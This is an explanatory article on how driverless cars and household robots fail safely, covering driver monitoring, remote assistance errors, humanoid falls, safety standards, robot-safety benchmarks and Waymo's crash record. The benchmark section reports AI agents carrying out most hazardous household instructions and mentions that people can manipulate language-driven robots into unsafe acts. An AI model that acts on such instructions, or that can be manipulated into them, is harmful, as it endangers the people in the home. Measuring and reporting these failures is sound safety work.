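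On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two police officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD switched on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was driving. Such incidents show that a monitor can miss a sleeping driver, but not how often it does or how many crashes it has prevented by waking people up.

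Even a camera that always works needs a sensible rule for when to warn. In the last three minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator looked down 23 times, but never for more than 6.9 seconds. A monitor that warned only after ten seconds of looking down would never have warned the operator. A stricter one could add up short glances, but it would also repeatedly warn drivers who were checking a mirror or the speedometer, and some of them would look for a way to get around it.

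In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because the controls on Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, did not do enough to prevent misuse. The recall's software update made warnings more prominent and let Tesla suspend a steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, after finding crashes among the updated cars.

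A driver can also cause a crash by taking over. In Texas, a Tesla crashed into a home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Carmakers let the driver's pedals override the software because they assume the driver has better judgment.

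### The driver called back on request

A Level 3 driver only has to respond when the car signals them to take over, and people are much better at noticing an alarm than at watching for a mistake. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, Uber's system sounded an alert because it was shutting off, and the operator took control three seconds later. This was a single response by a trained operator who was awake, but it shows that someone who would soon fail to notice a pedestrian could respond promptly to an audible alert.

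At 130 km/h, a car travels 108 metres in three seconds, and a driver who has been reading email may grab the wheel before understanding the traffic. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, generally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car starts to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds, which is farther than its sensors can usually detect in detail, so it has to brake for a sudden obstacle without waiting for the driver. Takeover requests are useful for things the car can predict, such as the end of the motorway or approaching rain.

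Responsibility also shifts from the driver to the company at Level 3. Mercedes-Benz, for example, has said that it accepts responsibility while its Drive Pilot system is driving as intended. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act gives the person in the driving seat immunity that generally lasts until a handover period has ended. A company that is responsible until then has a strong reason to ask for help early and to keep the system off roads where it would often need help. The maker of a Level 2 system has less reason to do so, because the driver remains responsible even when the car swerves without warning.

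The rule has to define exactly when responsibility passes to the driver. In Tempe, the automated system switched off 0.02 seconds before the impact because the operator turned the wheel. Anyone who looked only at who was in control when the car hit the woman would conclude that a human was driving. A fair rule would give the driver enough time to understand the situation before holding them responsible for it.

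### The remote helper and the school bus

When a driverless car needs human help, it has to contact someone remotely. Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving in Austin, Texas, where an oncoming school bus had stopped to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, so state law required traffic in both directions to wait. The car stopped and then, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

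An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car in Austin drove past the school bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five vehicles with human drivers also passed the stopped bus. The incident was one of many school-bus violations by Waymo cars in the city, and it happened a month after Waymo recalled its software over the problem.

The car was acting correctly when it asked for help, and the human's answer led it to make a mistake. The NTSB has not explained the human's error or determined the probable cause. Its preliminary account doesn't include what the agent saw or how long the agent had to look. Four vehicles had passed the bus before the agent answered, which may have made it seem that the bus wasn't loading. The operators Bainbridge described took at least 15 minutes to get a feel for a process, while a remote helper joins partway through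 a scene and sees it only through the car's cameras.

A safer design would weigh the helper's answer against what the car has detected. Suppose the car's sensor data imply a 90 per cent chance that the signals are active, and helpers answer such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still about 16 per cent, which is far too high when children may be crossing. If a second helper also said "No", and the two made mistakes independently, the chance would fall below half a per cent. Their mistakes might not be independent if they watched the same poor video. A car beside a school bus can also wait until the bus moves off, which usually takes a minute or two.

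Delay matters less when the car is standing still. A car moving at 30 mph travels 72 metres if the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the remote helper, the helper needs 5 seconds to understand it, and the answer takes another 0.2 seconds to return. Remote assistance therefore suits cars that have already stopped or can safely continue until the answer comes.

The workload can also jump without warning. If 1,000 robotaxis each needed help every two hours, and eight helpers each took 30 seconds per request, the helpers would be busy about half the time and few cars would wait long. If a power cut then made each car need help again after six minutes of driving, the helpers could still handle only 16 requests a minute, and each car would soon wait about 56 minutes for every answer. Waymo's cars ran into a backlog of this kind during the San Francisco power cut.

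To judge whether a company has enough helpers, regulators need to know how many are on duty, how long cars wait for an answer at the busiest times and how often the answers are wrong. The number of helpers alone would not have revealed the problem in Austin, where a helper gave the wrong answer. A US Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote assistance operators, according to School Bus Fleet.

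### When there is time for a person

Bainbridge distinguished failures by how quickly they become dangerous, a distinction that works well for cars. If a process can safely be left for several minutes while someone works out what is happening, a person can shut it down. If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, the response has to be automatic, whatever it costs. If an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she says nobody should build the process.

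By that standard, a car has to brake for a pedestrian by itself and stay in its lane after its main computer fails. It also has to stay stopped after hitting someone, because remote staff may connect too late to stop it, as they did in the Cruise crash. A driver who is watching can catch some mistakes that develop over three or four seconds, such as a late response to a queue of traffic ahead. Makers should not rely on this alone, because the driver may be looking at a phone.

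People are far more useful once the car has stopped. After the Waymo crash near the school in Santa Monica, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Both tasks required judgement but didn't have to be done within a second.

Managers have even longer to act. Koopman reports in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop running its cars during school bus hours until it had fixed the problem, and that Waymo refused. He notes that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars. He wants companies to decide in advance what evidence of lawbreaking would make them suspend a service.

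## How does a household robot stop without hurting anyone?

A robot vacuum that gets into trouble can stop and wait for its owner, and so can most household robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, mainly domestic machines for the mass market. They sold only about 7,000 full-size humanoids, meant for commercial and professional use. The figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, so the true totals may be higher.

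### Bumpers, cliff sensors and blades

A robot vacuum usually has a sprung bumper that closes a switch when it touches something, and cliff sensors underneath that shine infrared light at the floor and measure the reflection. If the reflection disappears, the robot backs away from what is probably a staircase. Neither failsafe needs a learned model. An engineer can test the cliff sensors by sending the vacuum towards a stair edge once a minute. If it stops 3,000 times in a row, which takes 50 hours, the maker can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the robot misses fewer than one edge in 1,000 on that floor and in that lighting.

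These sensors detect very little. A black carpet can absorb so much infrared light that the robot registers a drop and won't cross it. If the owner tapes over the sensors to fix this, the vacuum may later fall down the stairs. The bumper can't distinguish a table leg from a baby's arm, but this hardly matters because a 4 kg vacuum moving at 0.3 m/s has only 0.18 joules of kinetic energy.

A robot mower can bump into someone gently and still injure them with its blades. Its lift sensor responds when someone tips the machine, but a hand lying flat in the grass may not lift it at all. Suppose the mower moves at 0.4 m/s and its blades sit 20 cm inside the edge of the housing. The blades reach the hand half a second after the edge does. If they need two seconds to stop, even a sensor that reacts instantly when the edge touches the hand is too late. Designers therefore also need a housing that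 keeps hands out and blades that do less damage.

*Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, a 2021 study, examined this weakness by testing 18 robot mowers on dead hedgehogs of four weight classes in three positions and grading the damage from 0 to 4. It found that an encounter could injure or even kill a hedgehog, depending on the model, and it needed a separate category for runs in which the mower failed to detect a juvenile. Some models had pivoting blades, which fold into a protective frame when they hit something harder than grass, while others had fixed blades, which stay exposed. A folding blade is an attractive failsafe because it still works after every sensor has missed the animal. The study doesn't show how often mowers meet hedgehogs, and it is only indirect evidence about children.

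The available figures on children's injuries cover lawn mowers of every kind, so they don't measure the risk from robot mowers specifically. *Pediatric lawn mower-related injuries and contributing factors for bystander injuries* reports that mowers injure about 10,000 American children a year, and that 5 per cent of the injuries result in amputations. About a quarter of the injured children are under five. Injury rates have hardly changed in 40 years, despite stricter safety requirements. Using a robot mower removes the risk that an adult will reverse a ride-on machine over a toddler, but it also means there is no operator who might notice the child in time.

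### When stopping means falling

A two-legged robot can't stop as simply as a robot vacuum. Engineers usually stop a fixed robot arm by applying the brakes and cutting the power, but a humanoid with locked joints can fall over because it is standing on two small feet. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), an IEEE study group advises engineers to assume that any locked pose is unstable.

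The average humanoid in the group's survey is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. For a slightly heavier robot of 68 kg whose centre of mass drops 0.9 metres, the energy released is

E = mgh = 68 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 600 joules

If a robot of average height toppled like a stiff pole, its head would hit the floor at roughly 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. The robot would land with the same energy as a 10 kg bag of flour dropped from about 6 metres. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the fall would take about 1.2 seconds, too little time for a parent across the room to reach a child. Prather and Keller warn that the robot could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath.

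How often this would happen depends on the home. Suppose a robot falls once in 1,000 hours, works four hours a day, and has someone within falling distance 5 per cent of the time. It would fall about three times in two years, and it would fall near a person about once every 14 years. The true rate is probably higher, because falls are more likely when someone is close to the robot, such as a child pulling on its arm.

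Injury records can't yet replace such guesses, since few households have owned a humanoid for long. Tech Briefs (2025) reports that Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, referred to a recent video of a humanoid robot having a "meltdown" in a talk at the Automate trade fair. Such a video is evidence that a robot can malfunction violently, but not of how often this happens. Wise also complained that the industry lacked even a basic red button that stops a humanoid.

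### What should the red button do?

Prather and Keller outline a scale of responses to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. At level 0 the robot loses power, and at level 1 it applies brakes. At level 2 it curls up regardless of what is around it. At level 3 it checks its surroundings and moves to a safe position as quickly as it safely can. A stricter version of level 3 keeps enough power in the joints to do this after the main supply fails. A level 4 robot always moves so that a collapse would not endanger anyone nearby, for example by leaning away from them.

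From level 2 upwards, the emergency stop starts a movement, such as kneeling. Someone may press the button because the software is misbehaving, and the same software might then control how the robot kneels. A separate, simpler controller for kneeling would reduce this problem, much as a fallback controller does in a car. The robot could also let its arms go limp at once while its legs stay powered, although it would then drop whatever it was holding.

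Kneeling takes little energy. If it lasts two seconds and the motors draw 500 watts, the robot uses 1,000 joules, about 2 per cent of the energy in a full phone battery. But its computer, balance sensors and leg motors all have to work for those two seconds. If kneeling lowers the centre of mass by half a metre before the power cuts out, a 68 kg robot has about 270 joules left to release in a fall, instead of 600.

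| Remedy | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled kneeling | Lowers the body before power goes | Needs working legs and a clear patch of floor |
| Reserve power | Keeps the joints working after the main battery fails | A little weight, and no help if the controller is at fault |
| Low mass | A 30 kg robot releases about 265 joules in the same fall | Less strength for lifting and less weight to brace against a load |
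| Soft covering | Lengthens the impact and spreads the force | Bulk, trapped heat and cleaning |
| Tendon drive | Motors in the body pull cords, so the limbs can be lighter | Cords stretch and wear, which can make movements less exact |
| Wheeled base | A wide, heavy base stands up without power | No stairs, and trouble with high thresholds |

Padding helps more in a bump than in a fall. If 5 cm of foam absorbed all 600 joules from a fall at one spot, the average force would be 12,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a small car. The force would be lower in a real fall, because the energy would spread over several points and also deform the robot, but padding alone would still not be enough.

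Prather and Keller found that every humanoid maker except 1X and Clone used a hard outer shell. 1X advertises its NEO at about 30 kg, with tendon-driven joints and a soft polymer body. Figure has since announced foam padding and a textile covering for Figure 03. These are sensible choices, but a buyer comparing the two robots would also need to know how often each one falls and how hard it lands on a dummy. Prather and Keller propose a test that could measure how hard it lands, in which testers deliberately destabilise the robot and record the impact forces and its final position.

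A wheeled base solves most of the problem because the robot stays upright when its battery dies. A wheeled robot can't climb stairs, but that matters little to someone in a single-storey flat. Legs are easier to justify in a house where the laundry is upstairs, but a fall could also be worst there.

### How hard may a robot touch someone?

Mobile robots in warehouses mostly avoid hurting people by keeping away from them. Wise pointed out that this cannot work for a humanoid, whose main value is in touching things. The barrier function that kept a hallway robot half a metre from a person would also prevent it from handing that person a cup of tea. Designers of robots that have to touch people must therefore limit how hard that contact can be.

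Factories already have rules for stopping robots safely. *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* (2025) reports that the latest revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated an earlier specification for robots that work beside people. The standard doesn't apply to robots in homes, but ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that designers can borrow its principles.

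A common way to calculate a speed limit treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring. The energy of the collision compresses the spring, so the highest speed that keeps the force below a limit F is

v = F / √(μk), where μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

Here k is the stiffness of the contact, m₁ is the moving mass of the robot's arm and m₂ is the mass of the body part. With a 4 kg arm, a 40 kg upper body, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an illustrative force limit of 150 newtons, the arm may move at up to about 0.5 m/s. A covering that made the contact a quarter as stiff would double this speed limit to about 1 m/s, and a lighter arm of 1 kg would raise it almost as much. If the original arm picked up a 2 kg pan, the speed limit would fall to about 0.4 m/s.

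The formula holds only if the surface is blunt and the person can move away. If someone is caught between the arm and a wall, the force on them builds until the motors can push no harder, so the robot needs a separate limit on force. Neither limit helps much if the robot is holding a knife, because even a small force can push a sharp point through skin. The safe speed therefore depends on what the robot is holding, and the robot may need a learned model to recognise the object.

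Some useful jobs require more force than a gentle limit allows. To take half the weight of a 70 kg person getting out of bed, a robot has to push with about 340 newtons, more than twice the limit in the example. Prather and Keller say that holding a person like this is beyond the current standard for collaborative robots. A care robot would need to apply a large force slowly and over a wide area while keeping its own balance. Losing power would endanger the person leaning on it.

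### Standards for the factory and the home

The published standard for home robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers mobile servants, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. According to Prather and Keller, it requires makers to minimise instability, such as overturning, and refers them to wheelchair stability tests. Those tests don't suit a legged robot, whose base of support changes with every step. A companion ISO document describes safety tests, but the manufacturer decides which ones are needed, and with what settings, based on its own risk assessment.

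The new edition of ISO's standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. It also covers commercial service robots and, according to ISO's summary, considers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision avoids the hardest part. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that people and robots change each other's behaviour, so safety can't be a property of the machine alone. For example, an elderly man may stop suddenly when a robot approaches, causing it to change course and startle him. Lee says the standard recognises such hazards but sets no binding criteria or test methods for them. He also objects that older adults, often the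 main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the rules.

Lee argues that visitors, pets, clutter and frail residents are normal in a home, so a robot that is safe only without them is hardly a domestic robot, even if nobody can test every household. He is right, but "safe relational behaviour" is too vague for a test laboratory. The laboratory would need something measurable, such as whether the robot stays upright and out of the way when a person with a walking frame stops in front of it. The committee would then have to choose how slowly that person walks, and Lee wants it to make such choices openly.

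The ISO standard that deals directly with balance, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1), applies only to workplaces where public access is barred or restricted, not to homes. For household robots, it refers to standards such as ISO 13482. ISO 25785-1 was still a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which implies publication around mid-2028.

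Neither standard therefore fully covers home humanoids. The 2014 edition of the standard for home robots has no suitable test of active balance, and the standard that does address active balance excludes the home. A separate ISO project, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is intended to set common requirements for industrial and service robots, but it is only a working draft, and the law does little to fill the gap in the meantime.

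Even a standard written for homes would need to measure safety differently from the industrial one. The main safety functions of industrial robots must meet Performance Level d, which is an hourly failure rate. Prather and Keller argue that an hourly rate is a poor measure of balance because falling depends on what the robot is doing and what disturbs it. A robot might never fall on a clean kitchen floor but fall every time a dog runs between its legs. They recommend using the car industry's analysis of performance insufficiency and note that no standard test yet exists for balance as a safety function. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer addressed standards.

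### Harm without force

A monitor that checks distances, speeds and forces would allow a robot to hand a child a bottle of tablets or leave a pan of oil on the heat. A 100-gram bottle moving at 0.2 m/s delivers 0.002 joules, far too little to trigger any force limit, but the child could be seriously harmed by swallowing the tablets. The oil may catch fire ten minutes after the robot has gone to fold the laundry.

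*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for the common-sense rules that keep a robot from causing harm. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy or point a knife at a person. Nobody can write down every such rule, so developers increasingly rely on large models that have learned about kitchens and medicines from text and images.

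Simple barriers still guard against the worst foreseeable cases. The owner can lock the medicine cabinet, and a hob can switch itself off after a set time. Software can also keep the robot in the kitchen while the hob is drawing power, which requires a meter but no understanding of cooking. But each barrier takes away something useful. A robot that can never touch medicine can't bring an elderly woman her evening tablets, which may be a main reason her family bought it.

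### Can a robot recognise a bad idea?

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model detects this kind of danger. Sermanet and colleagues started with ordinary images from the cameras of robots and people doing everyday tasks. They used one model to generate a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator to produce the altered image. They used a model to generate a situation and several instructions for the new picture, and people voted on which instructions were undesirable. Other questions came from hospital injury reports.

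A model can also be given a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that it reads before it answers. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen while the stove is still on. The model's answer was that this broke the rules and that the robot should turn the stove off first. With the best constitution, answers matched people's judgements 84.3 per cent of the time, more often than with constitutions written by hand or with none. Automatically rewriting the rules of one generated constitution raised its match rate from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

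With an 84.3 per cent match, about 157 answers in 1,000 differed from people's, whereas engineers can show by direct testing that a cliff sensor misses fewer than one edge in 1,000. The comparison is harsh because ASIMOV concentrates on difficult cases and some of the disagreements are refusals of harmless requests. The score also dates from early 2025, and newer models may do better. A more lasting problem is that models generated most of the questions, which may leave out some dangers.

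Answering a question about safety is also easier than acting safely. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) surveys tests in which a model controls a simulated household robot. In SafeAgentBench, from 2024, 450 of the 750 tasks were hazardous, and agents refused only 5 to 10 per cent of those. AGENTSAFE, from 2025, tested perception, planning and execution separately, using 8,100 hazardous instructions. Even models that perceived the scene well refused almost none of them. Both results are old for this field, but they are a reason not to treat a good score on safety questions as evidence of safe behaviour.

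The order of a robot's actions matters too. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes another test, IS-Bench, which checks 388 risks in 161 household scenes. Some conditions must be met before a particular action. For example, the robot must switch off a hob before wiping it. Others need only be met at the end, such as the hob being off. A robot that wiped the hot hob and then switched it off would pass the second check but fail the first. According to the survey, telling agents to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

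*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced the ASIMOV-2.0 test, which includes videos and limits specific to a robot's body, and draws on injury records from about 100 American hospitals. According to the summary in *ARC* (2026), models understood danger better in text than in video, none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot body, and small models that run on the robot scored below large ones in the cloud. Designers must therefore choose between the better judgement of a large model and the faster response of a small one. If a cloud model takes one second to reply, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels half a metre before the answer arrives. Google DeepMind added a further test, ASIMOV-Agentic, when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

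*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can identify the exact moment when a robot's action becomes dangerous in a household video. It also describes a way to avoid the delay by using a fast model to look for warning signs and a slower one to interpret them. The fast model treats any object within 50 cm or in the robot's hand as a warning sign, so almost every chore will trigger it. The slow model can then recognise, for example, that a sealed container in a microwave may explode.

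A model could score well on many tests by labeling everything near a stove unsafe. *GuardianBench* (2026) guards against this by pairing the same scene with contrasting instructions. In a scene with a candle on a table, "move the candle under the curtain" is dangerous but "put the book on the shelf" is harmless, so the picture alone doesn't determine the right answer. *CAPSafe* (2026) similarly links each household hazard to the robot action that may trigger it. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,092 tasks based on a single moment with 540 that follow a longer sequence, because a series of reasonable steps can end badly.

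These tests are good at identifying models that should not control a robot, but they provide much weaker evidence that a model is fit to control one. According to the survey, they mostly use household simulators, which lack real conditions such as grease or a tired parent. There are also risks beyond ordinary mistakes. Sermanet and colleagues note research showing that people can manipulate language-driven robots already on sale into unsafe acts.

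### A remote operator in the kitchen

A person could judge the medicine bottle better than most models. The International Federation of Robotics says current humanoid applications often need a human to control the robot remotely. 1X openly offers this with NEO, letting owners book a session for an employee to steer the robot through a chore it hasn't learned. 1X says owners can put rooms off limits and have the software blur people in the video. Prather and Keller list privacy and cybersecurity among the main risks of home assistants, and both become more serious when a stranger can steer a camera around the home.

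A remote operator can't act as the failsafe for balance. A robot leaning by five degrees will hit the floor before the operator's command reaches it if the video arrives 0.2 seconds late, the operator takes a second to react and the command takes another 0.2 seconds to arrive. The robot's onboard systems have to keep its balance, limit its force and respond to the emergency stop.

Safe stops also have to work when the home's internet connection fails. A robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil is still dangerous. Brettin and colleagues' rule for remotely driven cars in roadworks would suit household robots well. Under that rule, the operator should start a chore only if the robot can end it safely on its own. For frying, the robot must be able to put the pan down, switch off the hob and move away from the people in the room without help.

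## What does the record of driverless cars show?

Humanoid household robots are too new to have a useful injury record, but driverless cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. Nearly all the usable evidence comes from Waymo, which reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It calculates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes.

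### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo starts with the crash reports that NHTSA requires from operators of automated vehicles. For the most serious crashes, it also requests the police report. It counts the crash, regardless of who was at fault, if the police recorded anyone inside or outside the Waymo car as killed or incapacitated.

The human figure comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo adjusts the human rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that collides with another car after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but counting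 crashes would make its rate look twice as high as theirs.

The results differ by type of crash. These are the crashes in which someone reported an injury:

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
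| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 |

The gap is smallest for rear-end crashes, probably because a careful robotaxi can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind.

For injury crashes of all types, Waymo raises the crash rate for human drivers to account for the 32 per cent of crashes that are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent, rather than 82 per cent.

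The 95 per cent reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo's published percentages imply that its cars had only three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, while human drivers would have been expected to have about 58. By chance, Waymo's cars could easily have had one or six. To allow for this, Waymo uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing a certain number of rare, independent events. If the cars' true average over this distance were 8.8 serious crashes, they would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of having three or fewer, and if it were 0.62, they would have the same chance of having three or more. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from 0.62 to 8.8 crashes. Compared with the 58 expected of human drivers, that is a reduction of between 85 and 99 per cent.

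A few missed cases would not overturn that result. Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown when it cannot get a police report in time. If three such crashes were serious, the count of serious crashes would double, but the reduction would still be 90 per cent.

Bias in the comparison is harder to rule out. Robotaxis often drive empty between passengers, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also down by 82 per cent. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that critics want more independent evaluations because much of the data comes from Waymo. Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, who finds the consistency between cities reassuring.

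### Why the number of deaths settles little

Waymo says its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, so it does not publish one separately. Kalra and Paddock calculated for RAND that the threshold would be 275 million miles if there were no deaths. Waymo's cars had driven almost that far by June, but passing the threshold would prove less than it seems to.

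The threshold applies only if nobody dies, and a single death raises it to about 435 million miles. The threshold is based on the national death rate of 2013, which mixes rural highways with city streets. It also assumes that the car stays the same, whereas Waymo adds up the miles driven by every version of its software. Even a fleet that met these conditions would have shown only that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

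The choice of human death rate also matters. At the national rate, people would cause about three deaths in the 271 million miles Waymo has driven. In a study of city streets by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, which works out at six over Waymo's distance. This figure is higher partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts twice.

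By Waymo's count, it has had at most three fatal crashes. If it had three, a fleet no better than human drivers would still have had about a 15 per cent chance of having that few. If it had none, the chance of such a fleet matching it would be about 1 in 400. The conclusion about deaths therefore depends on whether a handful of people survived their crashes, and that is too few people to support a firm claim in either direction.

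### An outside check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute, reviewed the federal crash reports by hand for *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from July. They began with 1,692 reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates to get 977 separate incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or occurred while a person was driving, which left 736.

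Most of these crashes were too minor to compare with police records, because robotaxi companies had to report even a light scrape. The researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company's name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent. Waymo's cars were involved in 64 of those crashes while driving about 50 million miles without a human driver.

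| Area | Waymo: crashes per million miles | Human drivers: crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 31 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 25 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 6 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 2 |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 64 |

Overall, Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 60 to 75 per cent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure even though the researchers used a different method and an earlier period.

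The Austin figures show almost nothing, because two crashes in 555,000 miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.4 and 13 per million miles. In San Francisco, Waymo's lead over human drivers was only 35 per cent. The institute compared Waymo's cars with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, while the robotaxis mostly kept to the dense city, where driving is harder. Waymo (2025) adds that police records in California miss many crashes without injuries, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. Both explanations are plausible and suggest that the 35 per cent is an underestimate.

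The study has some of the same weaknesses as Waymo's. It relies on Waymo's published mileage and leaves out freeways, which the driverless cars did not use at the time. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody was aboard the driverless car in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes. Judging which crashes a person would report is also subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case.

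Some categories contain too few crashes to be useful. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than expected, but the true rate could have been anywhere from 62 per cent lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a fleet can beat the human average and still not be safe.

The two studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same city streets. Neither study measures freeway driving, and they provide little evidence about other companies' cars.

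### Crash reports without mileage

Operators of driverless cars in the US have to report their crashes but not the distance they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute counted ten police-reportable crashes each for Zoox and for a group of smaller operators. Ten crashes would be worse than the human rate over 2 million miles but far better over 20 million, and nobody outside the companies can say which distance is closer. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all claim to be safer than human drivers (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026), but only Waymo has published enough for others to check.

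Raw crash counts can also make a company's cars look more dangerous than they are, because larger fleets tend to have more crashes. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been in 536 of the 572 crashes involving automated vehicles in California in 2026, as of 19 November, but Waymo also runs by far the largest fleet. In Los Angeles, its crashes tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road, while a Los Angeles Times analysis found that its crash rate per mile was falling.

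Trends in the federal reports have also become harder to follow. Since June 2025, companies can leave out a crash with no injuries and less than $1,000 of damage, unless their vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved. This spares researchers many trivial reports, but a drop in reported crashes after that date may reflect the new rule rather than better driving. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage every month, broken down by place and by whether a person was supervising. This would be little extra work for the companies, since they already record it.

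### School buses

Crash rates miss traffic violations that don't cause a collision. Atlanta's public schools recorded six cases between May and 11 November 2025 in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop arm out, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Austin school district had counted 19 by 20 November, about one and a half a week. In one Austin case, the car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Nobody was hurt in any of the cases in either city.

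Waymo traced the fault to software designed to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo's recall report, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), the software could classify a car that was yielding to a school bus as obstructing it, and the car would then drive on to clear the way. The recall covered software released from 20 August 2025. If any of Atlanta's cases came before that date, the recalled versions cannot have caused all of them.

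Waymo finished updating about 3,000 cars on 17 November and announced a recall on 5 December. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the update had improved performance to "a level better than human drivers in this important area", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). His statement did not include how many stopped buses the cars had encountered or how often human drivers pass them, so outsiders could not check the claim.

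BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin district listed at least five violations that occurred after Waymo told it about a fix. Some of those may have involved cars still waiting for the update. But the district's 20th citation came by 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished the update. Two more incidents followed in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. The first happened after a remote worker wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were off.

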